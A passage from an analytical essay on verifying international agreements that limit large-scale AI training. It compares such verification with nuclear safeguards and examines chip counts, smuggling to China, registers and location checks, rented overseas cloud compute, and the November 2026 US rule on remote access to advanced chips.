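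The record under the Additional Protocol looks much better, with no known major failure. But Baker calls the protocol nearly untested at finding secret weapons facilities, and knows of only one state, Iran, that may have pursued a weapon while applying it. Inspectors there sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. At least some of the leads came from other governments. One success is weak evidence about how often inspectors would miss a violation, since a system that misses half of all violations would still pass a single test half the time. The protocol may also have deterred states from trying, in which case the lack of tests is partly a sign of success.

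### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can also lose track of facilities that a state has declared. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined the campaign. According to a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

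The IAEA has also lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Just before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the stock was still unaccounted for in November 2026, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

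Iran and Western governments disagree about who is responsible for the disruption to inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle prevents its inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed under military threat. A second war began in February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's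 latest request is for "incremental steps" towards renewed access.

In 2023, Baker expected governments to worry about revealing the locations of their data centres, but thought the problem manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Those two countries could each deter an attack. A weaker country that has watched the strikes on Iran may fear that declaring its data centres would help an enemy target them. It isn't clear how much Iran's declarations mattered, since Israel and the United States probably knew about most of the sites anyway, but that may not reassure a government deciding whether to sign an agreement.

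### Where the comparison with AI holds

Baker expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying rules on large-scale training. Baker argued that governments could reduce the main foreseeable obstacles to ones that nuclear agreements had already overcome. They would first need to find ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable cost, and to set up a limited verification system that they could expand later. This early study dealt mainly with checking chips that inspectors can reach, and the comparison with nuclear agreements is mixed when it comes to hidden clusters.

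Chips leave no trace like uranium's, and Baker noted that AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling. A hall that once held a cluster may still have large power lines and cooling equipment, but swabbing its walls cannot reveal whether the chips trained a model or rendered a film. Inspectors would need to find the hardware or its records.

Short-notice inspections could still work against a large site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at eight per server, has 12,500 servers, so workers would have to remove one about every seven seconds to clear the building within 24 hours. But they could move a cluster of 16 chips in a van, and could erase the files on a cluster of either size before inspectors arrived.

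**An undeclared data centre may have an innocent purpose.** States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a violation. But banks, film studios, universities and hospitals all have ordinary reasons to own AI chips, and some might fail to report them. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would still have to establish what it had been computing. They would also face many false alarms, which could exhaust the patience of the countries they visit.

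**Chips are easier to count but far more numerous.** Uranium passes through large plants as gas, powder and liquid, so small measurement errors add up, and inspectors have to judge whether missing material was stolen or mismeasured. A chip is a single object that can carry a serial number, but companies have sold millions of AI chips worldwide. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections, for which the IAEA budgeted about $150 million in 2022. The estimate assumed that the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres and that developers couldn't use ordinary consumer chips to get around them. It also predates most of the recent growth in data centres.

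**AI training leaves less time for detection.** A covert nuclear programme usually needs years to build a plant, produce material and make a weapon. This gave intelligence agencies time to notice Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor before any of them contributed to a bomb. An AI cluster that stayed hidden for as long as Natanz, about two years, could complete eight 90-day training runs. The warning time needed depends on what amount of hidden compute would matter, and nobody has agreed on a threshold equivalent to the significant quantity used for nuclear material.

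**Advanced chips come from fewer places than uranium.** Many countries have uranium, and Baker describes its sources and processing equipment as relatively decentralised. Only a small number of factories make advanced chips, so AI may be easier to verify than nuclear material, at least for chips that nobody has made yet.

**A large cluster needs much more power than a secret enrichment plant.** A centrifuge plant that can supply one bomb a year needs perhaps a few hundred kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. The cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, hundreds of times as much. Intelligence agencies found Fordow inside a mountain, so they should have a good chance of noticing a load of that size. A project that uses fewer chips for longer, or spreads them over many buildings, would be much harder to detect.

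Nuclear safeguards also grew in stages, from research reactors to all declared facilities and then, after Iraq, to undeclared ones. Baker recommends a similar path for AI because governments accept intrusive checks more readily after they have lived with milder ones. But six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Model Additional Protocol, and the IAEA drew its first broader conclusion only in 1999. In 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force. AI developers now release major models several times a year, so an agreement that covered only declared clusters until a scandal forced governments to add the rest could be out of date long before they fixed it. Negotiators could avoid part of that delay by including a right to visit undeclared sites in the first agreement, even if inspectors seldom used it at first.

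## Whether missing AI chips would show up in a count

A chip count is a subtraction. The verifier starts with every AI chip that factories have made, then subtracts the chips that owners have declared and the chips that have worn out or gone to scrap:

chips unaccounted for = produced − declared − retired.

Each of the three figures contains errors, and a cheat can exploit them. A factory can leave a batch out of its records, an owner can declare chips it no longer has, and a data centre can write off working chips as scrap. Any of these makes the remainder look smaller than it is.

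Suppose factories have made 50 million H100e, which is close to the actual world total. The other inputs in this example are invented. Owners have declared 46 million and 3 million have been scrapped, leaving one million missing. If the production and declared figures are accurate to 0.5% and the scrap figure to 10%, the errors are 250,000, 230,000 and 300,000 H100e. If these errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 450,000, so the true number missing is probably between 550,000 and 1.45 million. Even if the count had shown none missing, several hundred thousand H100e could still be hidden.

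### How precise the count must be

The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the total. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million by late 2026. Sales figures give a similar total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that chipmakers sold about 13 million H100e that year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, which implies sales of about 33 million more in 2026.

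A 1% error in counting a stock of 50 million H100e leaves 500,000 unaccounted for, enough for five clusters of 100,000. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a 1% error would leave 2.5 times as much unaccounted for each year.

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Unexplained at 1% error | Clusters of 100,000 | Error needed to rule out one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 2 | 0.5% |
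| 2026 | 50 million | 500,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 1.25 million | 12 | 0.08% |
| 2028 | 310 million | 3.1 million | 31 | 0.03% |

As the total stock of AI chips grows relative to a hidden cluster, a count has to be more precise to show that chips are missing. Better chips make detection slightly harder because a cheat has fewer of them to hide. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s needs only about 45,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

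Outside analysts' estimates are far less precise than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. It leaves out smaller chipmakers and does not subtract retired chips. These limits are reasonable for a project that set out to measure the growth of AI, but an error of even 5% in the world total would be enough to hide 25 clusters of 100,000 chips.

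Manufacturers know how many chips they shipped, so the "produced" figure could be very accurate if they shared their records. But the number of chips installed would lag behind it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chipmakers record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months more. At 33 million H100e a year, a one-month delay would leave about 2.7 million H100e in transit or storage at any time. A verifier could not distinguish these chips from stolen ones by comparing totals alone, and would have to track individual shipments.

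### Smuggling to China as a test

Smuggling provides the best real test of whether missing chips show up in a count. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would supply more than half.

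Nobody could count these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at two points and compared the results.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, covers diversion, which is when chips leave legitimate supply chains outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s as diverted or missing, and two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies smuggling. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks journalists and prosecutors detect.

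The estimate depends most on the share of smuggled compute that the allegations cover. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a 25% share and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws thousands of plausible values for each uncertain input, gives a median of about 530,000 H100e smuggled.

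The other estimate covers resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one handles, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The average has a narrower range than either estimate, which is justified to the extent that the two go wrong for different reasons. Both rely heavily on press investigations, and five cases appear in both, so the range should probably be somewhat wider.

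*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled shell companies that re-export small lots, and front companies that pose as cloud providers, buy large lots and re-export part of them. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with a claimed stock equal to about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The two 2024 estimates are similar, but this is only modest support for either, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

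Public records show how chips reach China more clearly than how many get there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The last pathway it describes is opaque ownership, as with Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount. The university purchases and the 50 shipments total about $15 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case.

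A mismatch in trade records comes closer to a real chip balance. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, the gap corresponds to about 180,000 H100e. But an analyst could see the gap only because Chinese customs recorded the servers. The importers had broken American rules, not Chinese ones, so they had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. A government running a covert project could keep the servers out of both countries' records.

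### What the smuggling record implies

Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3% of the world's AI compute had escaped export controls by the end of 2025. Ruling out a single hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents now requires a count of the world's AI compute that is off by no more than 0.2%, so a verification regime could miss at most about a fifteenth of the share that escaped export controls.

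Outsiders were able to estimate the loss, which is encouraging, but their range is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 H100e each. They could produce it only because smugglers talk to reporters, advertise online and sometimes end up in court, whereas a state that diverted chips for its own secret use would not need to advertise.

The evidence also came late. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025. They brought charges ten months later, in March 2026, which left enough time for three 90-day training runs.

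On the other hand, the export controls were weak. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the US budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million a year. In 2025, CNAS was still recommending that owners be required to notify the government when they re-exported or resold a chip. American officials also had to work without the help of the country where the chips ended up. We can therefore infer little from the failure of these controls about a regime in which every chip has a registered owner and inspectors can ask to see it.

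If China joined an agreement, it would have to outlaw the resale market that it now tolerates, which should put most commercial smugglers out of business. The remaining adversary would be a government, with its own customs service, its own factories and no need to make a profit. The measures below would probably work fairly well against private smugglers, but it is less clear how well they would work against a state.

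### Monitoring factories and their suppliers

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring each new chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly until workers install it at a declared site. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would have few plants to watch, because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips use a manufacturing process that perhaps two or three of its plants support. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factory exits by letting inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving a monitored plant.

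A dishonest factory could still under-report its output, so inspectors need another source to check its reports against. AI chips contain stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor, and two or three companies make most of this memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks memory, processor dies and packaging separately for each chip designer. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments to calculate how many AI chips the industry could make. A verifier could do the same calculation with audited shipments.

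Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a factory receives eight million stacks, enough for at most one million chips. If the factory reports 950,000 chips and blames the difference on defects, inspectors should ask to see the 50,000 ruined chips. If the chips were as powerful as the B200, 50,000 of them would have more computing power than 100,000 H100 equivalents. Factories would therefore have to keep their scrap until inspectors had counted it.

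The weak point of this comparison is that memory can also go uncounted. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a technique that has begun to catch on among smugglers. Memory that reaches an unmonitored factory can go into chips that appear in no production figures, so inspectors would have to track memory from the plants that make it.

### Registers and location checks

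A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as governments' vehicle registers do for cars. The list would be small enough to manage. A July 2026 New York Times report, quoted in the newsletter issue *Weekly*, put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million, counting physical chips rather than H100 equivalents. The United States alone registers more than ten times as many vehicles.

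A register can have all its paperwork in order and still be wrong about where the chips are. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. A shell company can truthfully register as the buyer and then ship the servers abroad.

Regulators can catch some of this by checking whether a buyer could plausibly use what it bought. According to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), a Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total, so anyone comparing a register with Thailand's data centres should have noticed the mismatch.

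A register would be more reliable if chips could report their location. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had worked with two colleagues to study ways of tracking chips' locations. They wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and a method based on timing signals met all four criteria. Mailing chips in for inspection, inspecting them by video, inventory software and satellite positioning each failed at least one. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the timing method always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did, although Feldgoise says it has serious limitations.

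The timing method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

This suits export controls, where the question is whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It is much less useful for finding a hidden cluster in the same country as the declared one. Moving a chip 50 kilometres from its declared site adds about half a millisecond to the round trip, which could easily be ordinary network delay.

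A determined state could also fake the reply. Each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of this key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in the declared data centre to answer for a chip elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of that work adds that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms secure enough for an agreement would take another two to five years to develop, though engineers might be able to retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

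### Counting chips by hand

The Megaspeed case shows how a physical count can go wrong. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there.

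Outsiders still cannot tell whether Megaspeed is missing 50,000 chips or almost none. Nvidia was checking one of its own largest customers in Southeast Asia, and a count that continues at new warehouses after the first result gives an owner time to move servers between sites. A credible count needs an independent inspector, serial numbers, and seals or cameras that stop anyone from presenting the same server twice.

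As with nuclear material, inspectors could check a random sample. They would draw serial numbers from the factory records and ask to see the matching chips. They couldn't draw from the owners' declarations, which would leave out any hidden chips. If 0.2% of all chips were in a hidden cluster, a random sample of 1,150 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one hidden chip.

Honest losses make the result harder to interpret. Suppose ordinary owners cannot find 1% of their chips because of bad records, theft or unreported breakages. A sample of 10,000 would then turn up about 100 missing chips if there were no covert project and about 120 if there were one. Chance alone would often move the number by 10 in either direction. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but it would help only if the verifier knew that the rate of honest losses was 1% and not 1.2%.

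Fines for lost chips could help by giving owners a reason to keep better records, which would lower the rate of honest losses. The pattern of missing chips could also help, since honest losses should be scattered among thousands of owners, whereas chips for a hidden cluster may trace back to a few buyers or production batches. A careful state would try to avoid such a pattern by taking a few chips from many places, but that would involve more people.

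### Gathering chips in known sites

Counting would be easier if the chips were in fewer buildings. Scher and colleagues would turn existing large data centres into monitored sites and move smaller clusters into them. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A possible timetable would give clusters above 100,000 H100 equivalents ten days to come under monitoring and those above 10,000 another 30 days, with smaller ones to follow. They acknowledge that staging the process gives states more opportunity to hide chips while inspectors are busy with the big sites.

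Once the chips have been gathered, any undeclared cluster above the limit is a violation, whatever its purpose. But the method depends on finding the clusters first, and a state can sabotage its own collection effort. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections for that case. Gathering also puts a country's chips where its government can easily seize them if it decides to leave the agreement.

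### Chips made in China

Most of the evidence on smuggling concerns chips that foreign companies designed and sold. A country that makes its own chips doesn't have to smuggle them in. China's share of AI compute is still modest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

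Even for a modest chip industry, an estimate of output can be off by a large number of chips. Suppose outsiders estimate Chinese production at one million H100e a year, with an interval from 700,000 to 1.4 million, which is about as precise as Epoch AI's sales estimates usually are. The interval spans 700,000 H100e, enough for seven clusters of 100,000 each. Narrowing it would require foreign inspectors in Chinese chip factories and access to the factories' records of memory, wafers and scrap.

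China would have the same worry about the United States. According to the same Epoch AI page, 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American company's production figures unless their own inspectors could check them. Neither government is likely to accept a count that covers only its own suppliers.

### Chips that wear out

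Retired chips barely affect estimates of today's stock, because most chips are new and Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Retirements would matter much more under an agreement that slowed production. If the stock levelled off at 50 million H100e and chips lasted five years on average, owners would retire about 10 million H100e every year. If 1% of those retirements were faked, a covert project would gain 100,000 H100e a year.

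Inspectors should therefore watch the destruction of chips as closely as their manufacture. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify that they have been destroyed, so that nobody can repair them for use elsewhere.

Wear would eventually weaken a covert project too if it couldn't replace its chips, but this may take longer than a lifespan of three to six years suggests. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity. A covert project that couldn't get newer chips would keep the old ones running for as long as possible.

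### Chips sold before an agreement

Chips already in use are the hardest to count. Scher and colleagues would begin with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with what owners declare. They argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible, but a sales record may lead only to a shell company that has since closed.

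Much of the stock should be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all five have good reasons to know where their chips are. If their share is about the same now, other owners hold between 14 and 15 million H100e. Tracing 98% of those would be impressive but would still leave about 290,000 missing, enough for nearly three clusters of 100,000. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. Applied to today's world stock, that less demanding standard would leave 750,000 H100e unaccounted for.

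Registering chips early would leave inspectors far fewer to trace later. Chipmakers sold more computing power in 2026 than in all previous years combined, and almost all of it was in chips that left the factory without being recorded in any international register. If sales keep growing at the same rate, another year's delay would add the equivalent of about 80 million H100 chips to the untraced stock.

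## Computing power that is rented or located abroad

A register of owners doesn't show who is using the chips, because the owner of a cluster, the country that hosts it and the company that runs jobs on it can be three separate parties. Each can make a truthful declaration that omits what the cluster is used for.

One recent deal appears to involve three countries. It concerns Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Tencent will get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. A British declaration of AI chips on British soil would omit these. Indonesia could list the building and its operator without knowing about Tencent, and Tencent could list every data centre it owns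 without including these chips. If a GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, the 6,000 chips equal 13,000 H100e or more and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over seven months.

### Which records would expose a rented cluster

Suppose a developer declares one million H100e, which is everything it owns or rents in its own name. A sister company rents another 30,000 H100e for a year from a cloud firm in a third country, and the developer's engineers train a model on them. Under the assumptions used earlier, the rented chips deliver about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that year, more than the 100,000-chip cluster delivers in 90 days. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the rent is about $530 million.

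| Record | Who holds it | What a verifier could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the chips | Chipmaker and server maker | The cloud firm bought them, and where they went |
| Contract and invoices | Cloud firm | The sister company rented 30,000 chips |
| Payments | Banks | Who paid the rent, and where the money came from |
| Company registers and group accounts | Registrars and the parent's auditor | The sister company and the developer have the same parent |
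| Logins and data transfers | Cloud firm and network operators | The developer's engineers used the machines |
| Electricity use | Utility in the host country | The chips were busy |
| Code and job records | Developer | What the engineers trained |

Nobody outside the developer's corporate group has all the information needed to connect the chips to the developer. The cloud firm can connect the chips to the sister company, and the auditor can connect the sister company to the developer, but they have no reason to share what they know. An auditor who checks only the developer's own accounts may never see the rental.

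The developer could instead use a friendly firm with different owners. The company registers would then be useless, and the payments would probably become the best lead. Few small firms can spend $530 million a year on computing power, so somebody has to reimburse this one.

### What is known about Chinese rentals

Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese companies, because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post story that put China's remote access to foreign cloud capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million H100 equivalents is about 2% of the world's stock, or ten clusters of 100,000, and is in the same range as estimates of all the chips smuggled into China. The Financial Times report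 puts Nscale's leases to Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, at about $3 billion.

Renting was generally lawful. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Tencent would therefore have needed a licensed supplier to fill its own hall in Indonesia, but it could rent identical chips in a neighbouring hall without a licence. These cases show how hard it is for outsiders to see who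 uses a cluster, but they are not in themselves evidence that anyone broke a rule.

The rules that apply to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia struggled to count, depend on who owns it. If it is an independent Singaporean business, it could lawfully buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers until November 2026, but if its ultimate parent is in China, its suppliers needed a licence from 2023 onwards. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Finding all of its servers would show where the chips are, but not who controls the company or who has been logging in.

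The US government doesn't seem to have had a list of tenants either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, prompted the review nearly four years after the first controls on selling such chips.

### The American rule of November 2026

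On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls from the sale of chips to their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries, indirect access, and computing done on the companies' behalf.

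The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. That many H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia have at least 17 times the threshold performance. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company could try to stay under the threshold by renting at unconnected sites, but it would need about 130 sites to get 100,000 H100s.

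If a data centre starts with European customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese one, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a licence for the change. A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters have to report the exempt shipments, and Stan says the reports are monthly.

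The paperwork is probably the most valuable effect for a verifier. Data centres and chip exporters now have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so there should be a file on each large tenant. BIS learns of a Chinese tenant through a licence application, whereas previously it had no general right to be told. The exemption reports should show which American companies are receiving chips in five important host countries.

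All of this information goes to one government, and it covers some users much better than others. A Chinese official would learn nothing from the rule about whether an American developer was training a secret model in Malaysia. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for such systems, but the same chips can train a language model, and someone would have to notice if the company switched them to that use.

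The rule may also push training back to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, and its view that Chinese developers may train at home while serving customers from abroad. That may be a success for export control, but it would make verification harder. A verifier with questions about a cluster in Indonesia can approach the cloud firm, the firm's home government and the Indonesian government, whereas in China it would have to rely on the government whose restraint it was checking.

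The policy could still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group expects American policy to settle somewhere between dealmaking with China and robust enforcement.

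### Customer checks

Banks must find out who their customers are and where their money comes from. Cloud firms could make similar checks on large tenants, identifying the ultimate owner, the people who will log in and the purpose of the work. American rules already include some of these checks. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 BIS has considered some exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose parent companies are there.

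Such checks work best when the cloud firm has something to lose and no interest in keeping the secret. In the worked example, an honest provider would ask the sister company why it needed 30,000 chips, and would discover in an afternoon that it and the developer share a parent company. If the developer controlled the provider, however, its own staff would be doing the checking.

The chipmaker can put some pressure on cloud firms, since they need its goodwill to get more chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires overseas cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese customers. A percentage is a poor limit here because it doesn't cap the number of chips Chinese companies can rent. If the quota applies to capacity, a provider with 200,000 chips could rent 98,000 to Chinese companies and still meet it. Nvidia would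 also be checking its own customers, as in the Megaspeed audit.

A host government that wanted to shelter the project could keep even an honest provider from exposing it. The government could register a front company with plausible local owners, vouch for the project as a national research programme, and make it a crime to give customer records to foreigners.

### Matching the provider's records with the tenant's

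Customer checks identify who is renting the chips, and a verifier can test the result by comparing the cloud firm's sales records with its tenants' declared use. Suppose the cloud firm in the example has 50,000 chips, which offer 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The firm reports that it sold 30 million and that the other 6 million were idle. Its declared tenants report using a total of 8.4 million. That leaves 21.6 million chip-hours that were sold but not declared, equivalent to 30,000 chips running continuously.

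The firm might claim that those chips were idle too. But 30,000 busy H100s draw about 42 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, and idle ones draw much less, so the electricity bill would show that the claim was false. The firm might instead invent a film studio that rents the chips for animation, but a studio with a bill that large should have employees, films and a bank account.

Most cloud customers are not AI developers and would never file a declaration, so providers would have to name every customer renting more than a set number of chips. If the limit were 1,000 chips, the sister company could split its order among 31 front companies. Each would need its own contract, payments and cover story, and the provider might become suspicious if 31 new customers arrived together.

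Matching the developer's books against the cloud firm's works only if different parties keep them. A developer that secretly owns the cloud firm can write both. It may not have to pay rent either, in which case there would be no $530 million in payments to trace. Someone would still have had to pay for the hardware, and 30,000 H100s cost about $940 million at 2025 prices. Lenders on that scale usually want to know who the tenants will be, so their files would be worth requesting.

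An agreement could also count a provider's chips as the developer's own if the developer controls the provider or supplies most of its income. This rule would catch many honest cloud firms that have one dominant customer. They would face an extra audit, which seems a tolerable burden.

A host government has more ways to interfere, because it may control the utility, the banks and the cloud firm's licence to operate. The verifier would then have to rely on records held in other countries, mainly those of the chipmaker's sales and any cross-border payments.

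### Declaring use as well as ownership

The AI Futures Project's disclosure scheme requires developers to report the chips they use, and a stronger version would require owners to report as well. The cloud firm would declare 50,000 chips and name their users, while each developer would declare every chip it used and name the owner. Each rented cluster would then appear in two declarations, so a developer that omitted a cluster would be relying on the owner to omit it too.

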